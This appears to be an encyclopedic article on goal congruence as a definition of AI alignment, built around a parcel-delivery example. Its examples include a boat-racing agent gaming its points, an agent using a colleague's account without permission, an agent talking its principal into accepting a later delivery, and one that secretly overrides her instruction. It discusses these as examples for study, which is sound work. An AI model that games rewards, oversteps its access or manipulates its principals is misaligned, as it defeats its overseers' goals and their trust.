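# Goal congruence between AI systems and their designers as a criterion of alignment

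## Goals, outcome rankings and reward functions

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what people want of them. Researchers disagree about what would count as a solution. One answer is that a system is aligned when its goals match those of the people it acts for. A more exact version is that an aligned system ranks the possible results of its work from better to worse in the same way those people do. Goal congruence is the degree to which the two rankings agree. Most of the vocabulary comes from economics and decision theory, which have a detailed theory of rankings, and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical scores.

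### Principals, agents and a parcel

Economists call a party that delegates a task the principal and the party that takes it on the agent. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, apply these terms to AI, where the principal is usually a system's designer or user. They also use "agent" more broadly, for anything that interacts with its surroundings and can usefully be described as pursuing goals. How useful that description is depends on the context and is a matter of degree, so the concept has no sharp boundary. A rock rarely counts as an agent. A walking robot often does while it is running, but not once it is melted down for scrap. An AI system that sends parcels on request is an agent in both senses.

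Economists normally take the agent's goals as given. An employee has his own aims and his employer cannot watch everything he does, so the problem is to find a contract under which he still serves her goals. The designer of an AI system also helps set the agent's goals, which Korinek and Balwit regard as the more fundamental problem. On their account, the principal has to work out what her goals are and convey them to the agent, which then has to turn them into suitable actions. She also has to leave the agent some freedom, since it is of little help if it may not use its own knowledge and judgment, but that freedom also makes a mismatch of goals harmful.

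For example, a principal asks an AI agent to send a parcel. She wants it to arrive on Friday and has set a budget. The table gives the value that she and two different agents place on each of the four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Principal | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: arrives Friday, within budget | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| b: arrives Monday, within budget | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| c: arrives Friday, over budget | 4 | 6 | 4 |
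| d: never arrives | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An outcome here is an end state, described only by the day of arrival and the cost. The agent can reach outcome a by paying a courier or by using a colleague's account without permission. A history is the full sequence of states and actions that leads to an outcome, so these are two histories with the same outcome. Since the table gives outcome a a single number, it ranks both histories equally.

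### Ordinal rankings

The simplest description of someone's goals is a ranking of outcomes. The principal ranks the outcomes a, b, c, d from best to worst. Any numbers can represent this ranking as long as better outcomes get higher numbers, so 4, 3, 2, 1 works as well as 10, 6, 4, 0 or 1000, 3, 2, −5. Decision theorists call such numbers ordinal utilities.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), preferences over a finite set of options can be represented by an ordinal utility function if and only if they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, the person regards at least one as no worse than the other. Transitivity means that if the person regards a as at least as good as b, and b as at least as good as c, then they regard a as at least as good as c. The usual defence of transitivity is that people who violate it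 can lose money for nothing. Someone who has a, and prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, would pay a little to swap a for c, then swap c for b and b for a, and end up with a again but less money. Completeness is easier to doubt. It is far from obvious that everyone has, or should have, a view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to live to sixty.

Agent 1 orders the outcomes a, c, b, d. It agrees with the principal about the best and worst outcomes but puts punctuality ahead of the budget. Agent 2 orders them b, a, c, d, so it prefers Monday to Friday when both are affordable. Each agent disagrees with the principal about one pair of outcomes. Whether the two disagreements are equally serious depends on how one measures the overlap between rankings.

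### Cardinal utility

A ranking of outcomes is not enough to choose between actions whose results are uncertain. Suppose one service delivers on Friday half the time and loses the parcel the other half, while a slower one always delivers on Monday. With the principal's utilities, the risky service has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, which is less than the 6 for a certain Monday delivery. If her utilities were 10, 4, 3 and 0 instead, the ranking of outcomes would be the same, but the risky service would have the higher expected utility, 5 compared with 4. Averaging the numbers is therefore meaningless if they represent only the order of the outcomes.

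Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, got around this by using gambles to measure the distances between outcomes. On a scale where the best outcome, a, scores 10 and the worst, d, scores 0, the principal compares getting b for certain with a gamble that gives either a or d. If she is indifferent between them when the chance of a is 60%, b scores 6. If she is indifferent between c and the gamble when that chance is 40%, c scores 4. Utilities that include these distances are called cardinal.

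Read this way, the table shows attitudes to risk as well as the three orderings. The principal gives up a guaranteed Monday only for a gamble with a better than 60% chance of Friday. Agent 1 does so at anything above 40%, and Agent 2 never does, because Monday is its favourite. Two parties can also agree on the order but disagree about risk. An agent with utilities 10, 9, 1 and 0 would share the principal's ordering but turn down an 80% chance of Friday that she would accept.

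Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved when this kind of measurement is possible. Preferences over gambles have to be complete and transitive, and they have to meet two further conditions:

- Continuity: for any option that ranks between two others, some gamble on those two is exactly as good as it.
- Independence: if b is at least as good as c, then a gamble on b and some third option is at least as good as the same gamble with c in the place of b.

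All four conditions hold if and only if there is a utility function u such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by that result's probability.

The utility function is not unique. Every utility can be multiplied by a positive number k and increased by a constant m, so that u′ = k·u + m. Because the probabilities in a gamble add up to one, its expected utility also becomes k times the old value plus m, so the ranking of gambles stays the same. With k = 4 and m = 1, the principal's utilities become 41, 25, 17 and 1, and the 60% gamble still matches Monday for certain, since 0.6 × 41 + 0.4 × 1 = 25. Squaring the original utilities gives 100, 36, 16 and 0, which keeps the order of outcomes but changes the attitude to risk. The fifty-fifty gamble was worth 5 against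 Monday's 6, and is now worth 50 against 36. Conversely, any two utility functions that represent the same preferences over gambles differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant.

The zero point and the size of the unit are therefore arbitrary, which limits what one can compare between two parties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people who rank three holidays, including gambles among them, identically. One may love the top choice while the other merely finds it the least bad. Similarly, the two 10s in the first row of the table do not show that Agent 1 values outcome a as much as the principal does. One can compare the order of the outcomes and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, but not how much each party cares overall.

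Real principals may not fit the theory. In a problem from Maurice Allais (1953), many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second choice is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so independence requires the same answer both times, and no utility function fits the usual pair of answers. Korinek and Balwit add that people weigh several kinds of value against each other in ways that shift over time, which can produce behaviour that matches no utility function. Assuming that the principal has a utility function is a small idealisation for one parcel, but a much larger one when her goals cover most of what she cares about.

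### Reward functions

Reinforcement learning breaks a task into steps. At each step, the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a (not to be confused with the first outcome in the table), and the environment moves to a new state s′. The agent then receives a number, R(s, a, s′), calculated by a rule called the reward function. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its action in each state. During training, an algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over the whole task.

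"Over the whole task" has an exact meaning, which Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, set out in its standard form. The return of a history is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ·R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²·R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Here γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. Because chance plays a part, one policy can lead to many histories. The value of a policy, J, is its average return over those histories.

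Suppose the parcel takes two steps: the agent books a service, and then the parcel travels and ends in one of the four outcomes. Booking has a reward of 0, and the outcomes have the principal's numbers, 10, 6, 4 and 0, as their rewards. With γ = 0.9, the returns are 9, 5.4, 3.6 and 0. If the standard courier always stays within budget and delivers on Friday 80% of the time and on Monday otherwise, the policy of booking it has the value 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6) = 8.28. Booking an economy service with a 30% chance of Friday and a 70% chance of Monday has the value 6.48, and booking a premium service that always arrives on Friday but breaks the budget has the value 3.6. The reward function therefore ranks the standard courier first, the economy service second and the premium service third. A policy in an uncertain environment is a gamble over outcomes, which connects reinforcement learning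 to decision theory. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) accordingly defines an environment as a function that assigns to each policy a probability for every outcome.

Discounting can make the return depend on how an outcome is reached, even though every reward in the example depends on the outcome alone. If paying a courier takes one step more than using the colleague's account, because the agent first has to compare prices, a Friday delivery has a return of 8.1 by courier and 9 through the account.

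Different reward functions can put policies in the same order, much as different utility functions can represent the same preferences. Skalse and colleagues cite a theorem by Skalse and Abate on which changes to the rewards preserve this order in a given environment. Two such changes are multiplying all rewards by a positive constant and potential shaping, in which the designer assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward. Along any history, the additions cancel except for an amount that depends on the starting state, which no policy can influence. Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 5 for the state "service booked" and 0 elsewhere. The agent gains 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for booking and loses 5 a step later, which after discounting is also 4.5. A plain bonus of 4.5 for booking, with no later deduction, can change the order. If the agent can cancel, it does best to book and cancel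 forever, for a return of about 23.7, while a single booking and a delivery on Friday would bring 13.5.

The theorem also allows the designer to redistribute reward among the possible results of an action, provided the average stays the same. She could give a reward of 9.2 whenever the standard courier sets out, instead of 10 for Friday and 6 for Monday, without changing the order of the policies. But if the courier's Friday rate dropped from 80% to 50%, the original rewards would average 8 while the flat reward stayed at 9.2. Two reward functions that order policies identically in one environment may therefore order them differently in another. Skalse and Abate's three kinds of change, alone or combined, are the only ones that preserve the ordering.

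### Three senses of "the goal"

The "goal" of an AI system may mean what its designer wants, what its reward function scores, or what the trained system pursues.

When the designer and the principal are the same person, the principal's column in the table shows what the designer wants. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) separately considers the case where the preferences belong to a designer and a different agent does the learning, and notes that the designer may observe more than the agent does. For instance, the principal might hear a complaint from the colleague that never reaches the agent.

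The reward function often scores something simpler than what the designer wants. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* writes r* for the function that represents the designer's preferences and r̂ for the proxy reward that the agent optimises instead, because the designer cannot specify r* exactly. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) uses terms from Ortega and Maini (2018) to draw a similar distinction between the ideal specification, which is what the designer intended, and the design specification, which is what she implemented. The design specification includes the training environment and the learning algorithm as well as the reward function. A designer in a hurry might give the parcel agent a reward of 10 if the tracking page shows a delivery by Friday and 0 otherwise. This proxy gives outcomes a and c the same reward, and it gives a Monday delivery the same reward as a lost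 parcel.

Such a reward function is still evidence of what she wants. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that an agent should treat the reward function as an observation, made with particular training situations in mind, and infer the true objective from it. If every service in the training cases was within budget, the designer had no reason to mention cost. Her omission is therefore weak evidence about whether she minds paying more, and an agent that reasons this way has grounds for caution when it first encounters an expensive courier.

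A trained system's goal can differ from both what its designers want and what its reward function scores. The reward function shapes the system during training but does not guarantee that the finished system will aim at what the function scored. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that earned reward only for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which a partner showed it. When they substituted a partner that took a wrong order, the agent still followed it and accumulated negative reward. Whether such behaviour shows that a system has a goal in any stronger sense is a separate dispute.

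Goal congruence is a claim about the system that acts, so it compares the first of these with the last, and the columns for Agent 1 and Agent 2 show what the two trained systems pursue. They do not show how the mismatch arose. Agent 2 may prefer Monday because the designer swapped two rewards by mistake, or because it was trained on a correct reward function in weeks when every affordable parcel happened to arrive on a Monday.

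## The view that an aligned agent ranks outcomes as its principal does

The term "goal congruence" comes from management control, the branch of accounting that deals with how firms set objectives, measure results and reward people for meeting them. In *Integrating Justice and Trust in Management Control Systems*, Cugueró-Escofet, Fitó Bertran and Rosanas (2016) describe Robert N. Anthony as the field's leading figure. The term was in use by 1972, when a textbook by Anthony, John Dearden and Richard Vancil described a control system as a tool for fostering trust and goal congruence between bosses and subordinates. AI researchers have since proposed a similar but more demanding idea as a definition of alignment.

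### Goal congruence in firms

Vancil wrote in 1973 that under goal congruence, a decision that is good for any manager is also good for the corporation. Anthony and Vijay Govindarajan, in a later textbook quoted by Cugueró-Escofet and colleagues, wrote that the actions people take out of self-interest should also serve the organisation. Their weaker version was that the system should at least not encourage people to act against the organisation. The approach is still standard teaching. The textbook publisher OpenStax defines responsibility accounting as a way of encouraging goal congruence through the financial measures a firm uses to evaluate its managers.

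A manager can serve the firm's interests without wanting what the firm wants. Ballarín's *How to Design a "Fair" Control System* (1977) defines a goal-congruent system as one in which managers who pursue their own goals also act in the interests of the whole corporation. One of his examples concerns a division that the firm judges by its return on investment. Suppose the division earns $20 million a year on assets of $100 million, a return of 20%. A new project would cost $20 million and earn $3 million a year, a return of 15%. If capital costs the firm 10%, the firm gains from the project. But the division's return would drop to 23/120, or about 19%, so a manager whose bonus depends on that percentage would turn the project down. If the firm instead judged her by residual income, which is profit minus a charge for the capital used, the project would raise her result from $10 million to $11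 million, and she would accept it with her own goals unchanged.

Ballarín thought no system could be perfectly goal congruent. A divisional manager knows her market better than headquarters does, and if headquarters always knew the best decision, it would have no reason to delegate.

Other researchers measured whether the goals themselves matched. In *Goal Congruence in Brazilian Organizations*, Farris and Butterfield (1972) studied 189 professionals in 13 financial institutions and found a substantial lack of congruence between individual and organisational goals, though congruence was greater at higher levels. People with more congruent goals were also more involved in their work and less inclined to leave. The management literature therefore uses "goal congruence" to mean both goals that match and rewards that stop mismatched goals from doing harm.

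Economists study how delegation between people goes wrong as the principal-agent problem. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, describes three gaps in information that cause it. The principal may be unable to see what the agent does (moral hazard), she may not know what kind of agent she is hiring (adverse selection), or she may be unable to prove to a court what both of them saw (non-verifiability). Without such gaps, she could in theory write a contract that makes the agent serve her even though he wants something else. With them, an agent whose incentives are identical to hers can still do something she does not want. Conflicting goals are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for delegation between people to go wrong.

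Korinek and Balwit think the difference between hiring an employee and designing an AI system is smaller than it looks. They argue that incentives are a workaround for a principal who cannot reprogram the agent, and that programmers also use workarounds when old software limits what they can change. People also reprogram one another, as when parents try to instil goals in their children or military leaders try to inspire their troops.

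### Alignment as overlap

The clearest statement of the view for AI is in an appendix to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Askell, Bai and colleagues, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, wanted to train a text assistant, and for practical purposes they called an AI aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless. In the appendix they describe alignment more generally as the degree of overlap between how two agents rank outcomes. If agent A's only desire is to see agent B's desires satisfied, A is maximally aligned with B.

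Askell and colleagues argue that an assistant that is always helpful, honest and harmless towards a group of people is likely to be highly aligned with them, because it tries to serve their interests, including their interest in not being harmed or misled. In this argument, honesty matters only because people value it. If they did not value it even on reflection, Askell and colleagues write, an AI aligned with human values would presumably not be honest. They list honesty separately because of its practical importance.

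A footnote adds that a maximally aligned agent can still fail. It may be wrong about what B desires, wrong about the world, or unable to do what it intends. The parcel agent might wrongly believe that the principal prefers Monday, book a courier without knowing it is on strike, or have its card rejected.

The mistake about Monday makes the definition harder to apply. An agent with this belief orders the outcomes b, a, c, d, as Agent 2 does in the table of the previous section. The ranking it acts on differs from its principal's, but it is maximally aligned with her if one compares what they ultimately want. If someone corrects the mistake, the agent switches to Friday, whereas Agent 2 still prefers Monday. Maximal alignment in this sense therefore requires more than matching the principal's current ranking, because if she changes her mind, an agent that wants her desires satisfied will change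 its ranking too, but one that merely has a copy of her old ranking will not.

Overlap is also symmetrical, unlike serving someone. Two rankings may match because the agent adopted the principal's or because it talked her into its own. The maximal case is less open to this problem, since A's desire refers to B's desires and not the other way round. But A could still satisfy B's desires by giving her ones that are easier to satisfy, for example by persuading her that Monday is soon enough.

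Askell and colleagues call their account vague and list six questions that it leaves open:

- Which kind of ranking matters most: preferences, idealised preferences, wellbeing, ethical rankings or something else?
- How objective or subjective are these rankings?
- Should AI systems be aligned with their users, their developers, humanity or some other party?
- How should a system combine the rankings of several agents?
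- What exactly is "overlap"?
- How many different agents would count as maximally aligned?

They do not expect certainty on any of these questions and hope that progress does not depend on it, but they point out that anyone who trains a system may implicitly favour some answers. The last two questions are closely connected. If an agent ranks outcomes as its principal does but refuses gambles that she would take, it is maximally aligned when overlap concerns only the order of outcomes, but less than maximally aligned when overlap includes attitudes to risk.

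### Why define alignment this way

One advantage of this definition is that it separates what an agent wants from how good it is at getting it. Managers need the same distinction. *The Control Function of Management*, an article in *MIT Sloan Management Review*, explains that firms need controls because people are sometimes "unable or unwilling" to act in the organisation's interest. Training helps people who are unable, but it may not help those who are unwilling. Similarly, an agent that books a courier that is on strike would do what the principal wants if it had better information, but better information would only make Agent 2 more reliable at delivering on Monday.

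The distinction also shows that alignment is only part of what a principal needs. Suppose a clumsy agent shares her ranking exactly but delivers on Friday within budget only half the time and loses the parcel otherwise. That agent is worth 5 to her. Agent 2, which is fully competent and always delivers on Monday within budget, is worth 6, so she should prefer it even though it is misaligned. She should prefer the clumsy agent once it succeeds more than 60% of the time, and if it becomes fully competent, it is worth 10. As agents become more competent, mismatched goals account for a larger share of what goes wrong, which is one reason people who expect very capable AI systems care so much about goals.

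Another advantage is that alignment becomes a matter of degree. Agents 1 and 2 each agree with the principal on five of the six pairs of outcomes, and it would be odd to put them in the same class as an agent that wants the parcel lost. Counting pairs is only one way to measure overlap, and it treats every pair as equally important. The management researchers Cugueró-Escofet and Rosanas (2015), in *Justice*, also treat congruence as a matter of degree and distinguish weak from strong forms.

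The definition also applies to anything that ranks outcomes. Korinek and Balwit count organisations and governments as agents, so one can ask in the same sense whether a firm is aligned with its shareholders, an employee with the firm, and the firm's software with the employee. This makes economists' work on delegation relevant to AI. However, applying the definition to software assumes that the software ranks outcomes.

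LaCroix objects to separating goals from information. On his definition, an alignment problem can arise whenever the agent and principal have different objectives or an information gap exists between them. The agent with the mistaken belief about Monday would therefore have an alignment problem, although Askell and colleagues could call it maximally aligned. The dispute is partly about words, since both sides agree that the parcel arrives late and why. LaCroix's definition is more useful for judging whether principals get what they want, while the narrower definition is better for working out what to repair.

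LaCroix's substantive claim is more doubtful. He says that an AI agent has no inherent values and that its "values" are the objective function people program into it, so a perfect objective function would leave only problems of information and of conflict between principals. But a trained system may pursue something other than what its reward function scored, like the agent that followed a partner through coloured spheres in the wrong order. Its goals could then differ from the designer's even though the designer made no mistake in the objective.

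### When two agents have "the same goal"

"The same goal" can mean that two agents rank outcomes identically or that one sentence describes what both want. Suppose a courier has one Friday slot left, and two copies of a program each want it. The sentence "I get the slot" describes the goal of both copies, but they rank the outcomes differently, because each prefers getting the slot itself to the other copy getting it.

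| Outcome | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A gets the slot | 1 | 0 |
| Copy B gets the slot | 0 | 1 |
| Neither gets it | 0 | 0 |

The copies have opposite views of the first two outcomes because "I" refers to a different agent for each. The shared sentence is like a function that takes an agent and returns a ranking, and it returns different rankings for A and B. Comparing their goals therefore requires describing the outcomes without words such as "I" and "mine", as the table does. If both copies instead wanted a particular customer's parcel to have the slot, their rankings would be the same and either would give way to the other.

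Many human desires are self-regarding, meaning that they are about the person who has them, and these cannot simply be copied into an agent. If a principal thinks "I want my parcel to arrive on Friday", an agent with the same thought would try to send a parcel of its own. To rank outcomes as she does, the agent needs a different description of the goal, such as "her parcel arrives on Friday".

Identical code or training therefore does not guarantee congruence between two systems, even when neither is selfish. Suppose each copy works for a different customer and wants only to satisfy that customer's desires. If both customers need the last slot, each copy is maximally aligned with its own principal but opposed to the other copy. *The economic benefit of goal congruence and implications for management control systems* (2006) draws a similar distinction in management research between principal-agent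 alignment, a manager's acceptance of the organisation's strategy, and agent-agent alignment, the consensus among managers about that strategy.

### Assistance games

In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a mathematical framework that comes close to Askell and colleagues' maximal case. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. The cooperative version makes that inference part of a game between a human and a robot. Researchers now call this framework and its generalisations "assistance games".

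At each step of the game the human takes an action a_H, the robot takes an action a_R, and both receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state and θ (theta) stands for the human's preferences. Only she knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and revises these probabilities as it observes her actions. Both players try to maximise the expected return from a shared reward. The robot therefore has no aims of its own, and its objective depends on the true θ.

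For example, suppose the standard courier is full. The parcel agent can book the economy service, which this week will certainly deliver on Monday within budget, or the premium service, which will deliver on Friday over budget. The agent considers two possible values of θ. Under the first, the principal has the utilities from the table, so economy is worth 6 and premium 4. Under the second she cares more about punctuality, as Agent 1 does, so economy is worth 4 and premium 6. If p is the probability of the first value, then:

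- economy has an expected reward of 6p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 2p
- premium has an expected reward of 4p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 2p

At p = 0.5 both are worth 5. If the agent can first ask her which service she prefers, it will always choose the right one, but the interruption lowers the reward by 0.2, to 6 − 0.2 = 5.8. Asking is the best option whenever p is between 0.1 and 0.9, so the agent should act without asking only if it is at least 90% sure which kind of principal it has. It asks because her preferences determine its reward and it does not know them, so it needs no separate rule requiring it to consult her. She has no reason to mislead it, since they both receive the same reward.

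Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that a human who acts as she would on her own can be a suboptimal partner in such a game. She may do better by taking an action that is slightly worse in itself but lets the robot learn more about θ.

The framework depends on several idealisations. It takes θ as fixed, so the robot cannot gain by changing the human's preferences. This leaves out the worry that an agent might persuade its principal to accept Monday. The framework also requires utilities under different values of θ to share a scale. Multiplying only the second principal's utilities by ten leaves her preferences unchanged, but it makes premium the better booking even when the agent is 90% sure that it has the first principal, with an expected reward of 9.6 compared with 9.4 for economy. The principals' preferences do not determine which scale is right.

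The framework also stipulates that the robot's reward is the same as the human's. It describes how a maximally aligned agent should behave, but not how to build a system that has this objective. Finally, the human has to know θ. Korinek and Balwit doubt that people know their own goals this well, since those goals are often amorphous and hard to express.

### Which ranking?

If a person's instructions, choices and interests conflict, an agent cannot match all of them. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things an agent might align with. The right-hand column applies them to the parcel.

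| Target | What the agent does | With the parcel |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what the principal tells it to do | She says "get it there by Friday", and it spends ten times her budget |
| Expressed intentions | what she means | It understands that the budget still applies |
| Revealed preferences | what her behaviour shows she prefers | It pays for speed because she usually does |
| Informed preferences | what she would want if she were rational and informed | It sends the parcel slowly because the recipient is away until Monday |
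| Interests | what is objectively best for her | It picks the cheapest service because she is in debt |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this | It refuses to use the colleague's account, even if she tells it to |

Instructions are a poor guide when an agent follows them literally. Gabriel mentions King Midas, who got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold, and an agent in a boat-racing game that went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Instructions also do not fully rank outcomes. "Get it there by Friday" places outcomes a and c above b and d but leaves open how a compares with c. An agent has to fill these gaps using what it knows of the speaker's intentions, and Gabriel thinks this may take a complete model of human language and culture. Intentions can also be irrational, misinformed or harmful to others.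 A system that acts much faster than people may also face choices that nobody has formed an intention about.

Revealed preferences are closest to the utilities of decision theory, and Gabriel places the 2016 proposal by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in this category. However, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A principal who always books the standard courier could have the utilities in the first column of the original table or those of Agent 1. She could even be indifferent between all outcomes, since every choice would then be as good as any other. Korinek and Balwit say that one can translate back and forth between an agent's goals and its actions, but translating actions into goals gives many answers unless one makes further assumptions about how rational the person is. Choices also provide little evidence about situations that people rarely face, such as emergencies.

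Gabriel's deeper objection is that it is unclear why revealed preferences should have any authority. People choose things that harm them, for instance because of addiction, and some want others to fail. People who have had few opportunities may also have learned to want little, a point he takes from the economist Amartya Sen. An agent that ranked outcomes exactly as they do would help keep their opportunities limited.

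Aligning an agent with its principal's informed preferences avoids mistakes that come from ignorance and poor reasoning. It does not rule out malice, since on David Hume's view of rationality a fully informed and rational person can still have any aim. The agent also cannot observe informed preferences directly and has to correct the preferences it does observe. Aligning the agent with its principal's interests deals better with self-harm. Gabriel thinks people disagree relatively little about the main ingredients of a good life, such as health, security and social relationships. But something can be in a person's interest without her being entitled to it, as in Gabriel's example of stealing.

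He therefore favours values, meaning principles based on people's beliefs about what is good and right. These can leave room for the principal's instructions while limiting what she may ask for. They can be used without settling whether moral facts exist, because in practice a system could only align with beliefs about value. He holds that a maximally aligned AI does what it ought to do, judged from an appropriate standpoint. For Askell and colleagues, a maximally aligned agent wants the other party's desires satisfied. An agent would act the same way under both descriptions only if that party desires what she ought to. Askell and colleagues leave the matter open by including ethical rankings among the candidates. If an ethical ranking is chosen, the agent may be aligned with a principal's moral beliefs and still refuse what she asks for.

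### Whose ranking?

Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct from social alignment. A system is directly aligned if its goals are consistent with those of its operator, whatever the effects on others, and socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone affected. In one of their examples, Ted wants to screen job applications without racial bias and leaves race out of the training data. His system picks up on names, addresses and schools instead and still makes biased decisions. This is a failure of direct alignment because Ted did not get what he wanted. In another example, Mark builds a recommendation system that maximises engagement on a social network and keeps using it after learning that it increases political polarisation. This is a failure of social alignment, since the system does exactly what Mark wants but harms society.

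Ted needs a better implementation, but Mark does not think he has a problem, so a solution has to come from outside, through laws, social norms or markets. The theoretical benchmark for social alignment is a social welfare function, which combines the welfare of everyone affected into a single ranking. Korinek and Balwit consider this unattainable in practice and settle for a partial ordering, in which society ranks only some pairs of outcomes. This drops the assumption of completeness, so a system can match society's ranking only on those pairs.

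Askell and colleagues think it very unlikely that one AI could be maximally aligned with two people. If the two rank even one pair of outcomes differently, an agent cannot match both rankings. Askell and colleagues give the example of a person who wants help building a bomb to use against others. An assistant that refuses is to that extent unaligned with him, and they stress that choosing whom to help also determines whom the system is not fully aligned with.

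Averaging does not solve this problem. LaCroix criticises reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training language models on people's judgments of their outputs, because its standard form aims at average preferences and hides legitimate differences. Suppose one customer has the principal's utilities and another has Agent 1's. On average, a Monday delivery within budget and a Friday delivery over budget both score 5. An agent trained on the average would be indifferent between them, although neither customer is. LaCroix cites alternatives that preserve the disagreement, such as "jury learning", which models the judgments of several evaluators separately.

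He concludes that alignment is always relative to some principal and always partial, and that complete alignment with all relevant principals is incoherent for sufficiently complex systems. His claim that alignment is relative and partial fits the definition by Askell and colleagues, which treats alignment as a relation between two agents that comes in degrees. He goes further by predicting that alignment will become harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more kinds of people, because information gaps and conflicts between principals both grow. He presents this as a structural claim and supports it with examples rather than measurements. One example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which, unlike a general-purpose assistant, has a narrow task, an easily formalised objective and few people with a direct stake in it.

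## The view that alignment is something other than matching goals

Some researchers think a system can be aligned without ranking outcomes the way its principal does, or misaligned even if it shares her ranking. They judge alignment by what the system is trying to do, by the standards of the role it fills, or by whether people can stop and correct it.

### Trying to do what the principal wants

In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed that an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what she wants it to do. He called this "intent alignment" in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). His example of misalignment there was a system that wants the world to contain many paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. The definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability, so if the parcel agent books a Monday delivery because it misunderstood the principal,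 it is still intent aligned. Philosophers would say that Christiano means "what she wants" *de dicto*, so that the agent aims at whatever she wants, under that description. On the *de re* reading, it would have to aim at the particular thing she wants, which is a Friday delivery.

The main argument for this definition is that it divides the work of alignment well by separating motive from competence. An alternative is to write down the right objective and then build a system that pursues it, but this requires someone to anticipate the principal's whole ranking, and a competent system will act on any mistake. Under Christiano's definition, an agent with the right motive and an imperfect picture of the principal's ranking has reason to learn more about it, to ask her when much is at stake, and to avoid irreversible steps in the meantime.

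Intent alignment is close to the maximal case that Askell and colleagues describe, an agent whose only desire is to see its principal's desires satisfied. However, Christiano's wording does not require this to be the agent's only desire, or even one it has for its own sake. A courier's driver may care far more about his wages than about the parcel, but he tries to deliver it on Friday, as the customer wants, for as long as the firm pays him.

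A principal's desires also cover more than what she wants the agent to do. Suppose she tells the agent to leave a parcel to her, but it expects her to miss the Friday collection. The maximal agent has to weigh her wish to handle the parcel herself against her wish for it to arrive on Friday, and it might secretly book a courier. An agent that tries to do what she wants *it* to do leaves the parcel alone.

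Those who favour goal congruence can reply that intent alignment is their own view with more tolerance for error. An agent that tries to do what its principal wants has a goal that refers to her wants, and it ranks outcomes by how well it thinks they fit. This is a good reply for a devoted agent, but it does not cover the hired driver. They can also object that the definition counts too many failures as incompetence. An agent might talk the principal into accepting Monday with a bad argument that it sincerely believed, or give her options so unfamiliar that her judgment fails, and the definition would still count it as aligned if it was trying to help the whole time. Christiano does not deny that such failures matter, but he wants a separate name for the problem of motives. He also concedes that both "trying" and "what she wants" are imprecise. He points out that one cannot infer a system's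 motives from its training objective, any more than one can conclude that people aim at reproductive fitness because evolution selected for it.

### Incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a perfect reward function to a complete contingent contract, which would specify an agent's reward for every action in every state of the world, and argues that both are usually unattainable. People cannot foresee every circumstance, thinking through and drafting more terms costs money, and courts cannot verify everything. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but neither party means it to require delivery if a hurricane wipes out the crop. Designers of reward functions also overlook side effects and run out of time, and no known learning method can handle some of the rewards they would like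 to use. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore regard misspecified rewards as routine and largely unavoidable.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate the remedy with a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. It learned its route in an empty room, so when a vase later stands in the way, it knocks the vase over. A human worker whose contract pays by the box and does not mention vases would walk around it. She knows that law and custom add implied terms to the contract, and that if she breaks the vase she may have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. A general rule against disturbing things would not replace this knowledge. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody may care about the vase. But if the patients consider the vase sacred and believe that breaking it will hinder their recovery, it may matter after all. Hadfield-Menell and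 Hadfield therefore want the robot to predict which actions the surrounding community would condemn and count that against taking them, rather than rely on a fixed list of norms.

Specifying the easy parts of a task more precisely does not always help. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong incentives for measurable work can draw effort away from work that nobody can measure. A teacher on a fixed salary may serve pupils better than one whose pay depends on test scores. By analogy, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers of a self-driving car may need to weaken its reward for speed, which is easy to measure, so that a much less reliable reward for cooperating with other drivers can influence how it drives.

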